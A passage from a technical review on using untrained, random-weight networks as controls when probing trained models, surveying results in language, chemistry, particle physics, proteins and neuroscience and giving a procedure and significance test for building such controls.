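| Tree LSTM | 81.9 | 90.3 | 75.6 |
| BOREP | 81.8 | 88.5 | 75.3 |
| Convolution, three words | 79.8 | 88.7 | 74.9 |
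| Echo state network | 79.2 | 88.9 | 70.4 |
| Convolution, four words | 78.5 | 85.2 | 74.3 |
| Self-attention | 77.7 | 84.9 | 68.0 |

Enguehard and colleagues concluded that elaborate architectures gave almost no benefit without training. A convolution with a window of one word is the same as BOREP, and wider windows lowered the scores. Self-attention did worst on average, although it was becoming the basis of the best language systems. With random weights, attention mixes the words in a sentence arbitrarily instead of selecting the relevant ones. Adding information about word position made little difference.

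They point to one exception, the tree LSTM on question types, a task in which syntax matters. It beat BOREP by 1.8 points and the ordinary random LSTM by 1.1, but BOREP's own scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across five sets of random weights. The syntax also came from the Stanford parser, a separate trained system. The result therefore suggests that a random network can pass on grammatical structure it receives, but not that the random weights supply any.

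Their echo state network scored 70.4 on film reviews, while Wieting and Kiela's scored 78.1. Enguehard and colleagues used one fixed setting, with a spectral radius of 1.0 and half of the recurrent weights set to zero, whereas the 78.1 came from the search described above. The 7.7-point difference between these two random encoders of the same type is larger than most of the gaps between trained and random encoders in this section. Tuning may not explain all of it, because Wieting and Kiela's network still scored 76.7 with settings they had chosen for similarity tasks.

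An architecture's score before training is a poor guide to how well it will represent sentences after training. In 2018 experiments by Conneau and colleagues, an untrained gated convolutional network identified the main constituents of a sentence with 47.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.8 for an untrained LSTM. After both had learned to translate English into German, the scores were 81.7 and 82.2.

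### Translating with random layers

Translation requires generating a whole sentence rather than the single label needed for classification. In *Echo State Neural Machine Translation*, Garg, Cao and Ge (2020) built translation systems whose recurrent layers kept their random weights, in both the encoder and the decoder that produces the translation. They trained the word vectors, the attention that links the decoder to the encoded words, and the output layer. They also trained two numbers in each random layer, one that scaled its recurrent weights and one that scaled its input.

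Garg and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score based on the overlap between a translation and a human reference. With LSTM layers of 512 units, the random system scored 31.15 from English into French, and the fully trained system scored 39.15. From English into German, the scores were 18.92 and 26.75. They summarise the random system as reaching 70 to 80 per cent of the trained system's quality, though the percentage for Romanian was a little higher.

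They then made one part after another trainable in the English–French system:

| Trainable parts | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Output layer only | 4.44 |
| Output layer and word vectors | 26.63 |
| The same, with attention | 31.15 |
| The same, with the decoder | 35.21 |
| The same, with the encoder instead of the decoder | 37.98 |
| Everything | 39.15 |

Trained word vectors made the largest difference here too, adding 22 points. But they were trained together with the rest of the network, so they could adapt to its particular random layers and may have partly compensated for the untrained encoder. These results therefore do not measure what a random encoder adds to fixed word vectors. Leaving only the encoder random lowered the score by about 4 points, compared with just over 1 point for leaving only the decoder random.

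Replacing the LSTM with a simple recurrent network barely changed the random system's score, which went from 31.15 to 31.04. Garg and colleagues had expected this, because the LSTM's design mainly solves a problem in training recurrent weights. The amount of memory mattered more. When they let each layer's recurrent strength adjust, the spectral radius rose from 0.55 in the lowest encoder layer to 1.8 in the highest. Lower layers therefore favoured recent words and higher layers retained earlier words for longer, even though the pattern of random connections stayed fixed.

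### The encoders that came afterwards

Transformers soon replaced InferSent and SkipThought as the usual source of sentence vectors. Developers now commonly take a pre-trained language model and train it further to give related texts similar vectors. Such a model learns its word vectors together with the layers above them, so a random encoder has no separate, fixed set of word vectors to share with it. An untrained baseline can keep the trained word vectors, as Wieting and Kiela's did, or randomise them as well. GloVe added 5.4 points in their experiments, which suggests how much this choice could matter.

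## Does an untrained network come as close with other data and other architectures?

The gap between trained and untrained networks varies widely across fields. Linear probes recover molecular properties almost equally well from trained and untrained networks, but trained language models predicted the brain activity of people playing games more than six times as well as untrained copies. Training tends to add little when the input already contains the property in a simple form.

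### Where training added little

The network SynFlowNet designs molecules by choosing one chemical reaction after another. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, analysed a version trained to produce molecules with high drug-likeness, a standard score that combines properties such as size and polarity. The network receives each molecule as a graph of atoms joined by bonds and turns it into a vector of 256 numbers. A S and colleagues trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from the vectors of 32,054 molecules, then repeated the experiment with random weights in the network.

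The probe explained 58.6 per cent of the variance in drug-likeness when applied to the trained network and 58.1 per cent when applied to the untrained one. Training helped most with flexibility, where the gain was 0.036, and the untrained network did slightly better on molecular size. Chemistry software can compute all these properties directly from the input graph. Without any network, a linear probe on simple counts and a list of the small atom groups in each molecule explained 61 per cent of the variance in drug-likeness.

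Training did change the network, since only the trained version produces molecules with high scores. The reward was drug-likeness, but learning to choose good reactions did not make drug-likeness easier to read with a linear probe.

A S and colleagues used only one set of random weights, but the gap of 0.005 is well within the spread of 0.016 across splits of the probe data. A more serious limitation is that they ran the control only on random splits, where test molecules often resemble training molecules. When they tested the trained network on molecules whose core structures were absent from the probe's training data, its score for drug-likeness hardly changed, while the score from counts and atom groups fell from 0.61 to 0.57. The untrained network's score might also fall on such molecules, which would widen its gap with the trained network.

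Particle physics provides a second example. A time projection chamber is a gas-filled detector that records the path of a charged particle as a cloud of points, each with a position and an electric charge. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues, 2026) compares two encoders on data from two of these detectors. The PointNet encoder applies the same small network to every point separately and keeps the largest value in each dimension. The ResNet encoder repeatedly combines neighbouring points. Both produce 512 numbers for each recorded event.

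Wheeler and colleagues trained the encoders on simple two-class tasks, such as telling protons from alpha particles, and then probed them on other tasks. The magnesium tasks require naming a particle and its energy, and the oxygen and boron tasks require counting tracks. These are the accuracies of linear probes, in per cent, for encoders trained on data from the same detector:

| Task | Most common class | PointNet, untrained | PointNet, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
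|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium-20, three classes | 54.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 97.8 |
| Magnesium-21, three classes | 56.3 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 85.2 | 95.1 |
| Oxygen-16, three classes | 48.2 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 60.1 | 70.1 |
| Boron-10, two classes | 51.7 | 87.2 | 89.9 | 52.1 | 62.7 |

The choice of architecture mattered more than training. The untrained PointNet, with about 84,000 parameters, beat the trained ResNet, with 21 million, on every task. On the magnesium tasks, this is probably because the researchers had defined the classes by the particle's energy and track length. The largest values of many random combinations of coordinates show how far a track extends in many directions, which is close to the information needed to distinguish the classes.

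Wheeler and colleagues also compared how much probing an untrained encoder improves on always guessing the most common class with how much probing a trained encoder improves on probing an untrained one. They measured both gains in macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes. The first gain was larger in all 16 combinations of architecture, training task and probing task with a linear probe, and in 14 of 16 with a nonlinear one.

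The result for the linear probe depends partly on the use of macro-F1. On the boron task, always predicting the most common class scores only 0.34 in macro-F1, because the other class gets a score of zero. The untrained ResNet scored 0.51, although its accuracy was almost exactly the same as that baseline's. Measured by accuracy, training contributed more than the random weights in both boron comparisons for the ResNet, so the random weights contributed more in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The training tasks were also very simple, and a more demanding one might have produced larger gaps between the trained and untrained networks.

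An earlier study of proteins used encoders with far more training. In *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function*, Lu, Lu and Moses (2021) predicted measured properties of proteins, such as the brightness of a fluorescent one, from their amino-acid sequences. They compared three pre-trained encoders (the transformer ProtBert, an LSTM by Bepler and Berger, and the convolutional encoder CPCProt) with randomly initialised copies. Training ProtBert on 2.1 billion sequences had taken 23.5 days on 1,024 processors.

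On six collections of protein variants and two splits of the fluorescence data, the random encoders performed about as well as the trained ones. In two further tests on fluorescence, one-hot encoding, which records the amino acid at each position, gave the best results. Most of these data sets contain variants of a single protein that differ in a few amino acids, so the positions of the changes probably carry most of the useful information. Lu and colleagues averaged each encoder's vectors over the sequence, which discards much of that information. The small gap between the trained and random encoders may therefore reflect the averaging of the trained encoders' vectors as well as what those encoders had learned.

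Lu and colleagues also varied the width of a simple random network not designed specifically for proteins. Greater width helped on every task, but by very different amounts. For rhodopsins, which are light-sensitive proteins, the rank correlation between predicted and measured absorption wavelengths was −0.23 with 2 dimensions, 0.16 with 16 and 0.48 with 512. For an enzyme that breaks down plastic, the correlation was already 0.75 with 16 dimensions and rose little with more. For fluorescence, it never exceeded 0.11.

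### Where training made a large difference

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from people learning unfamiliar video games in a scanner that measured blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. For each moment of play, the researchers gave a language model a text description of the game as the player saw it and recorded the model's activations at the last token. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain from these activations. The regression serves as a probe, with brain activity as the label.

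They ran untrained controls for three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba, using brain recordings from 21 players. The trained models' correlations with brain activity were 6.4 to 6.9 times those of the untrained models, and were higher in all six groups of brain regions.

Even the strongest language models reached correlations of only about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas, so they explained at most about 1 per cent of the variance there. Much of the rest is noise in the recordings, but Botos and colleagues could not estimate how much, because no two players saw the same sequence of events. With scores this low, a ratio of more than six corresponds to a difference of less than 0.1 in correlation. The difference was still consistent across players, with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹.

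The regression included separate variables for button presses, the game and level, and elapsed time, and the reported score counts only what the activations added to these. Without these variables, an untrained model could have scored well just by giving different activations for different games. The researchers also tested the regression on levels it had not been fitted to. But for each player, they used the best layer of each model, which tends to raise low, noisy scores and so probably favoured the untrained models.

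The gap between trained and untrained networks is not always large for brain recordings. Botos and colleagues cite 2025 work by Paugam and colleagues in which networks trained from scratch on a video game predicted brain activity hardly better than random ones. The language models, by contrast, had been trained on a vast range of text before they were given text about these games. The gap may therefore depend more on what a network learned than on the kind of data being predicted.

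### An untrained LSTM and the brain activity of listeners

In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou and colleagues (2022) compared LSTMs, which are recurrent, with two kinds of transformer (GPT-2 and BERT) and with GloVe word vectors, which do not depend on context. They fitted a regression from each model's activations, before and after training, to the brain activity of people listening to an audiobook. They averaged the correlations over the quarter of the brain that responded most reliably to the story.

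The untrained LSTM reached an average correlation of about 0.063. When each model had four layers, it scored 0.016 higher than the untrained GPT-2 and 0.007 higher than the untrained BERT. Training added 0.031 to the LSTM's score, 0.045 to GPT-2's and 0.044 to BERT's. The untrained LSTM reached roughly two-thirds of the trained LSTM's score, and the gap between the two was much smaller than the gap between trained and untrained game players.

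Random word vectors with no network above them did as well as the untrained LSTM, so recurrence doesn't explain the LSTM's lead. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that both do well because their vectors identify words. A common word such as "the" occurs in both the training and test parts of the story, and a regression can learn the typical brain response to it if its vector stays much the same. They think a word's vector varies more with context in an untrained transformer, which makes the word harder to recognise. On this account, the untrained LSTM did best of the networks because it altered its input the least.

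The maps of the brain support this explanation. Pasquiou and colleagues mapped the tenth of the brain where each untrained network scored best, and the tenth where training raised its score most. The three architectures largely agreed on each map, but the areas they all shared on the first map overlapped by only 18 per cent with those they all shared on the second. An average over the whole brain does not show this difference. The areas that gained most from training were also similar to those where the trained LSTM beat trained GloVe vectors, so they probably respond to how words combine.

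The effect of adding layers was a further sign of learning. Going from one layer to four left the untrained LSTM's score almost unchanged and lowered the untrained GPT-2's by 0.006, but it raised the trained LSTM's score by 0.004 and the trained GPT-2's by 0.020.

### A recurrent network that predicts a game

An LSTM can also learn its training task without making the properties of interest any easier to decode. In *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained LSTMs on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. At each step, the LSTM received the player's action and eight numbers, which a separately trained network had compressed from the distances to the nearest obstacle in 180 directions. The LSTM had to predict the next eight numbers and whether the game would end.

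Zahorodnii then trained other LSTMs with a linear probe built into their objective:

L = L_pred + λ Σ (W_k r_t − f_k,t)².

Here L_pred is the error in predicting the next observation, r_t is the LSTM's hidden state at step t, f_k,t is the true value of property k, and W_k contains the probe's weights for that property. The sum runs over the bird's height, vertical speed and angle at every step. With λ at zero, the LSTM learns only to predict. With λ at 64, training also favors hidden states from which a linear probe can read these three properties.

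As expected, the three properties were easier to decode with λ at 64. Zahorodnii also probed for properties that were not in the objective, and these were easier to decode from a trained network than from an untrained one only when λ was 64. Training on prediction alone did not make them easier to decode, even though the observations depend on them.

One explanation is that the distances to obstacles already contain much of the information about where the bird and the pipes are, and an untrained LSTM retains recent inputs. Predicting the next observation might require little beyond this, or it might lead the network to store the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

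The gain on the other properties is harder to interpret. Zahorodnii takes it as a sign that the added objective encouraged a more complete model of the game. But the recorded games came mostly from an expert player, which steers the bird towards the next gap, so the bird's height probably correlates with the position of the pipes. A network trained to represent one would then make the other easier to decode. Training was also unstable. Only 7.5 per cent of the ordinary LSTMs with 128 units, and 30 per cent of those with the added objective, completed 500 passes through the data without diverging. The comparison with untrained networks covers only four LSTMs for each value of λ, so it is fairly weak evidence about predictive training in general.

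### What can a random transformer compute?

The argument from fading memory does not apply to transformers, because they have no recurrent state. Even so, Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found that transformers can solve several algorithmic tasks perfectly when only the token embeddings, position embeddings and output layer are trained. The attention and feed-forward layers kept their random initial weights.

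The tasks were addition modulo 199, recalling a value that followed a given marker earlier in the input, adding two ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a string of parentheses balances. These are the median test accuracies over ten runs, in per cent. The first three columns are for random transformers with two layers:

| Task | Input and output trained, width 1,024 | Only output trained, width 1,024 | Input and output trained, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
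|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 100.0 |
| Recall | 100.0 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 99.5 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 53.0 |
| Parentheses | 100.0 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

Only the second column resembles an untrained control in probing, where the input vectors are fixed and the researcher trains a readout. On modular addition, this readout got 47.9 per cent of the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, so it had memorised sums without finding a rule. Each number was a token with a random vector, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. When Zhong and Andreas trained the input vectors, the numbers formed a circle, which suits modular addition, and accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

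The perfect scores therefore show that a wide random transformer contains useful computations that suitable inputs can reach, but not that a probe on an ordinary untrained transformer would find the answers. In the recurrent translation systems of Garg and colleagues, training the word vectors also made the largest difference.

Zhong and Andreas attribute their results to what they call subspace selection. The trained input vectors keep the activations within a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute the right function. A wide network has more such directions, which is consistent with the failures at width 16. If this explanation is right, random transformers should also struggle when a task needs many directions at once. In one test, Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers to imitate small random target networks, and the error rose sharply as the target's width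 increased from 12 to 32.

Memorising arbitrary facts was much harder for random transformers too. Given up to 262,144 arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs, a fully trained transformer of width 128 learned 80.5 per cent of them, while a random one with trained input and output layers learned 4.5 per cent. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 predicted the next token about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. The random transformer's text was mostly grammatical but made little sense.

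*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends the idea to networks with no trained weights at all. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the random weights, a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples and counting the closest ones more heavily. The prompt does what the trained input vectors did for Zhong and Andreas. Because someone must choose the prompt for this purpose, the theorem gives little indication of what a probe would find when the same network reads ordinary text.

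### Do features in random transformers look meaningful?

Many researchers now study language models with sparse autoencoders instead of probes for chosen labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large set. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, corresponds to a concept. To check thousands of latents, they have a language model read passages that activate a latent and write a short explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to judge which marked words activate the latent, and its accuracy serves as the latent's interpretability score.

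Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each model with its trained weights, its weights from the start of training, and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In the largest model, interpretability scores for the random versions overlapped those for the trained version. Measures of how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were often similar too.

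A further control shows that these scores depend on each token having a consistent vector. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, the interpretability score fell almost to chance. A random network with consistent token vectors did well. Many of its latents respond to only one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to explain.

Trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents responded to only a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not show that a sparse autoencoder has found something learned, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing learned in trained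 models.

Other experiments have found clearer differences. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Their own results are consistent with this, since the gap was wider in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest. They also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, which found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. A chess concept such as a fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a latent that responds to a single token cannot represent it.

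The same uncertainty affects the molecule network. A S and colleagues found latents that responded almost only to molecules containing one element, such as chlorine or bromine. They fitted the autoencoder only to the trained network's activations, and they name the untrained version as the obvious next control. Atom types are part of the input, so an autoencoder fitted to the untrained network may well find such latents too.

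### When is a small gap likely?

The gap between trained and untrained networks tends to be small when the input features are informative, the targets are local, the layers are wide and the probe has plenty of data. This pattern appears across studies but has not been tested as a general rule.

Informative inputs are the best-supported explanation for why an untrained network comes close. The molecule network receives atoms and bonds, and the particle encoders receive positions and charges, so their inputs already contain information related to the labels. In modular addition, the tokens had random vectors, and a readout on the random transformer failed completely on new sums. Random token vectors are enough only when the score depends on recognising a token, as in the experiments with sparse autoencoders and, probably, with the audiobook.

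A local target depends on one part of the input and those close to it, as a word's part of speech usually does. Sums and maxima of many local values are similar, because pooling approximates them, and many molecular properties are of this kind. Counting tracks is harder because it requires grouping the points that belong together, and the PointNet encoder's gap was larger there than on the magnesium tasks. The gap was still only about three percentage points, so this condition is a matter of degree.

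Wide layers give a linear probe more random combinations to choose from, and the protein results show how much this can help. But width is not enough, because the combinations must also preserve the relevant information, and whether they do depends on the architecture. The PointNet and ResNet encoders both produced 512 numbers, but the untrained PointNet reached 87 per cent on the boron task while the untrained ResNet scored no better than chance.

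The evidence on how the amount of probe training data affects the gap between trained and untrained networks comes mainly from language tagging, where Zhang and Bowman varied the number of labels. Studies in other fields fit this evidence only loosely. The molecule probes had tens of thousands of examples and showed almost no gap, while the regressions on game players were fitted to very noisy data from a single scanning session of about two hours per person. These two studies also differ in almost everything else, so the amount of data may have little to do with the difference in their results.

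Training also affects the gap between trained and untrained networks. An encoder trained only to separate protons from alpha particles has less to learn than a language model trained on a very large amount of text. Gaps are also hard to compare across studies because some researchers report differences in accuracy and others ratios of correlations. A proper test would keep the encoder, its training and the scoring method the same and change one condition at a time, as Wieting and Kiela did for width and word vectors in sentence encoders.

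## How should an untrained control be built?

An untrained control should differ from the trained network only in the weights whose training the researcher wants to assess. Everything else should stay the same, including the batches of sentences and the tuning of the probe. The researcher has to choose which weights to randomise and how, and these choices determine what a gap between the two networks' probe results means.

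### A matching procedure

These steps are for a recurrent encoder that reads text, but most of them apply to other networks too.

1. Write down the claim. "Training taught this LSTM some syntax" may refer to the recurrent weights alone or also to the word vectors, and the two versions need different controls.
2. Build the control with the same code, so that it has the same layers, width and reading directions. A wider encoder makes a linear probe's task easier, and a bidirectional one can use words that a left-to-right one hasn't reached. The difference in direction was enough to put Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder slightly ahead of a trained one on supertags.
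3. Draw the random weights and biases in the same way as the trained encoder's own starting values. The scale of the weights and the forget bias determine how long an untrained LSTM retains its input.
4. Run the same sentences through both encoders in the same batches and with the same pooling. Then encode some sentences one at a time. If their vectors change, padding is affecting them. Changing the batch size should not alter the scores either, but Wieting and Kiela found that it did for encoders with this fault.
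5. Compare each layer with the same layer of the control. If the probe uses a learned mixture of layers, as Tenney and colleagues' did, fit a new mixture for the control.
6. Train the same type of probe on the same labelled examples. Choose its penalty on large weights separately for each encoder, from the same range of values and on validation data. A penalty that suits the trained encoder may prevent the probe from using the small traces that older words leave in an untrained one.
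7. Repeat the comparison with a tenth and a hundredth of the labels. A gap that looks small with plentiful labels can be large when they are scarce, as Zhang and Bowman found.
8. Repeat everything with new random weights, at least 19 times if the aim is a significance test at the usual 5 per cent level. Random encoders need no training, so this usually costs little.

### Which hypothesis does each control test?

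| Control | What a higher score for the trained encoder suggests |
|---|---|
| Random word vectors and random recurrent weights | Training improved the encoder as a whole |
| Trained word vectors and random recurrent weights | Training the recurrent weights helped |
| Random weights with the trained mean and variance | The arrangement of the trained weights matters, not only their scale |
| Trained weights in shuffled order | The same, with every trained value kept |
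| Tuned echo state network | Learned recurrence beats well-scaled random recurrence |
| Same architecture trained on another task | This training added something that other training does not |
| Noise in place of activations | The activations carry some information about the labels |

The choice of word vectors can determine whether a trained encoder outperforms its untrained control. Hewitt and Liang built a control by putting an untrained bidirectional LSTM on top of the trained word vectors from the language model ELMo. On part-of-speech tagging, the second layer of the trained ELMo did no better than this control. If the control had used random word vectors, the comparison would also have included what ELMo's word vectors had learned.

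*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example for a transformer language model, Pythia-160M. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations on the place names. Probes on the trained embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45. In 100 controls that kept these embeddings but had random layers above them, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's last layers scored clearly higher than the controls.

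The random layers had therefore made the information harder to read. When this happens, a trained layer can beat its control by preserving what the embeddings already contain. To show that the layer improved on its input, the researcher must also compare its probe with one trained on the embeddings alone.

If the control's word vectors are also random, its recurrent layers may not improve its score. Wieting and Kiela pooled random 4,096-dimensional word vectors and scored up to 72.1 per cent on film-review sentiment. When they passed random 300-dimensional vectors through a random LSTM with 4,096 outputs, they scored at most 66.4 per cent. A control with random word vectors should therefore be reported alongside a score for random word vectors alone, with the same width as the encoder's output.

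### Starting weights, trained scales and shuffled weights

The most exact control uses the trained network's own initial weights, from before training. Some developers, including Pythia's, publish these weights. They provide only one random network, but researchers can create more by repeating the original initialisation with new random seeds.

The initialisation used in training may not be the software's default. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes tests of whether the language model Claude could tell what small networks had been trained to do. The controls were untrained networks with the default initial weights of the software library PyTorch. One experiment also included untrained networks initialised in the same way as the trained ones, with orthogonal weight matrices and zero biases. Without these, Claude might have recognised the untrained networks by their default initialisation,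 which none of the trained networks had started from.

"Default initialisation" is also too vague a description for a recurrent network. The approximation by Fioratti and colleagues can be applied to an LSTM with 500 units and zero biases. With weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the default in Zhang and Bowman's software, the slowest-fading direction would keep about 38 per cent of its size after five words. With the range that Wieting and Kiela used, it would keep only 11 per cent.

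The choice of initialisation matters less when pooling gives the probe access to every position. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM averaged between 80.8 and 82.3 on ten sentence tasks under every initialisation they tried, except those with very large weights. Initialisation would probably matter more for a probe that has to recover information about a distant word from a single hidden state.

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations for each input, then applies a learned scale and shift. The control should keep this step, since it is part of the architecture, but reset the scale and shift to their starting values. Batch normalisation also stores averages of past activations, so the control needs new averages computed from its own random layers.

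Training often changes the size of the weights, and their size can affect probe scores even when the weights are random. Heap and colleagues built random Pythia models whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. On several measures, these models resembled the trained model more closely than the model at the start of training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training had changed the size of the weights so much. A gap between a trained model and the same model at the start of training may therefore partly reflect a change in the size of the weights.

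Shuffling the trained weights matches the trained network more closely, because it keeps every value, including the rare large ones. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues did this in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) with 19 networks trained on sound, nine of them built by other developers. They shuffled the weights within each stage of a network, partly because they did not know how some of the outside networks had been initialised. They used regression to predict listeners' brain responses to 165 natural sounds. Most of the trained networks predicted these responses better than a standard hand-designed model of the auditory cortex, but none of the shuffled ones did. Shuffling only slightly worsened predictions of responses that depend on sound frequency, probably because these networks separate frequencies whatever their weights.

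A shuffled LSTM can be a misleadingly weak control. If training has made the recurrent weights large, the same values in random order may make the network chaotic, and it will then score badly for reasons unrelated to what the trained network learned. The researcher should check the scale of the shuffled weights before using the control. Software often stores the weights for all of an LSTM's gates in one array, so the researcher should also shuffle each gate separately. Otherwise, the forget biases end up in other gates, and the control loses the trained network's memory length.

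A trained encoder may score lower than a tuned echo state network even if training improved it greatly, because the designer chose the echo state network's scales to suit the task. Two groups' echo state networks got very different scores on the same film reviews, so a report that uses one as a control should list the settings the researcher tried.

### Why noise is a weak control

Some researchers replace the activations with random numbers instead of randomising the network. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or other. A linear probe on the activations of the language model BERT got 94 per cent right. For the control, they drew a vector of Gaussian noise for each item, with the same variance as BERT's activations.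 A probe on these vectors got 47 per cent right. They concluded that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

The comparison is much weaker than it looks. Each noise vector is unrelated to the word it stands for, so a probe can learn nothing from it that applies to new text. Always answering "other" would score 70.1 per cent, well above the noise control. The control scored lower because Bei and colleagues gave the rare classes extra weight in training.

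Beating noise therefore shows only that BERT's activations carry some information about the words, and here the words alone are strong clues to the labels. Pronouns and proper nouns make up 79 per cent of the character items, and the 25 causality items consist of only seven different words, such as "for" and "because". Predicting each word's most frequent label might score almost as well as BERT. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a baseline that uses only parts of speech. An untrained BERT would be a stricter control than noise because its activations, like those of the trained model, depend on the words.

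*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which covers networks that process electrical recordings of the brain, shows how much the choice of control can matter. On one data set from patients with seizures, a pre-trained encoder called REVE scored 0.793 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Three untrained copies averaged 0.691, while a random projection of the raw recordings scored 0.505. The untrained copies achieved nearly two-thirds of REVE's 0.288 lead over the projection, all of which would seem to come from training if the projection were the only control.

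### Which baselines belong beside it?

Simpler baselines can help explain the untrained encoder's own score. If BOREP, which has no recurrence, scores as well as the untrained encoder, the recurrent architecture did not contribute to the control's score. Wieting and Kiela recommend using BOREP at the encoder's full width instead of a plain average of word vectors.

Baselines with a short window of text show how much context a task needs. When Tenney and colleagues let a probe combine each word with its two neighbours on either side, it closed 79 per cent of the gap between ELMo's word vectors and the full model. The probe matched ELMo at labelling phrases, so ELMo's score on that task is not evidence of long-range structure, even if it is far above an untrained encoder's. A list of the words in the sentence closed more than 70 per cent of the gap in classifying the relation between two phrases.

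A baseline can also leave out the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses one that predicts the labels from counts of three- to five-character strings in the text. When the task is to predict the next symbol, a variable-length Markov model can serve as a similar baseline. A trained network that beats its untrained control but not the Markov model may have learned only which recent symbols matter.

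The same paper includes a random projection of the trained model's hidden states to 64 numbers. This resembles BOREP but is not an untrained control, because the projection retains much of what the model learned. The paper describes it as a test of compression, not a chance baseline.

### How many random networks are enough?

A single untrained network gives no idea of how much the scores of such networks vary. The scores of many form a null distribution, against which the researcher can judge the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends putting B random networks through the whole probing procedure and calculating

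p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to have the highest score. The trained network would then come first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give.

Suppose five untrained LSTMs tag between 93.4 and 93.9 per cent of words correctly and the trained one tags 96.9 per cent correctly. None of the five reaches the trained score, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. A trained score of 100 per cent would give the same p. With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/20, or 0.05. If one of the 19 matches the trained network, p rises to 0.10. Allowing for one such match at the 0.05 level requires 39 random networks.

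Many published controls use far fewer random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares each of three language models with one random copy. In a search for interpretable features, the trained Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 and its random copy 0.608, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random copy's above-chance score to similarities between the input embeddings that survive the random layers. The difference between the trained model and its random copy is large, but with one random network this test cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

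A researcher with few networks can instead assume a shape for the null distribution. The three untrained REVE encoders scored 0.687, 0.691 and 0.696, and the pre-trained one scored 0.793. The test above gives p = 1/4. But if the scores of untrained encoders follow a normal distribution, a t-test that allows for the small sample gives a probability of about 0.1 per cent that another untrained encoder would reach 0.793. Three scores are too few to check that assumption, so it is best to report the individual scores as well.

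Testing several layers raises the risk of a false alarm. With 12 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent, though layers of one network are not independent and the true figure would be lower. Dividing the threshold by 12 solves the problem but requires 239 random networks. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random network requires only 19, because it is a single test.

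*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with 100 copies that have random weights. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from them. Training may still have affected the other layers, because the sentiment probes used only 1,000 sentences and the later layers' lead over the random copies tended to grow with depth. A report should therefore give the size of each gap as well as its p-value.

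The p-value also applies only to the trained network in the test. A claim about a training method needs several trained networks, because another training run might produce a different gap.

### Null networks that were trained on something else

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) used a null distribution that includes trained networks. The networks in the study learn to solve a physical equation, such as one for heat or for a shock wave. They take a position and a time and return the solution there. Linear probes predicted physical quantities, such as the steepness of the solution, from the last hidden layer. For each of the first six equations, the null set contained five untrained networks and 15 trained on the other equations. A trained network passed if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of this set.

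For the shock wave, the probe predicted steepness with an R² of 0.850, against a threshold of 0.425. For the heat equation, R² was close to 1 in every network, including the untrained ones. The trained network had solved that equation to within 0.1 per cent, but the solution is so smooth that almost any network's activations can reproduce it. An untrained control can reveal learning only if the property is hard enough that the probe fails on the untrained network.

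Patil and colleagues rejected the more common method of shuffling the labels. The physical quantities vary smoothly from point to point, as do the activations of any such network. Shuffling the values among the points destroys the labels' smoothness, so every quantity scored more than five standard deviations above its shuffled version, whether or not training had helped. In language, shuffling tags among words similarly breaks the link between a word and its tag, a link that an untrained encoder can also use.

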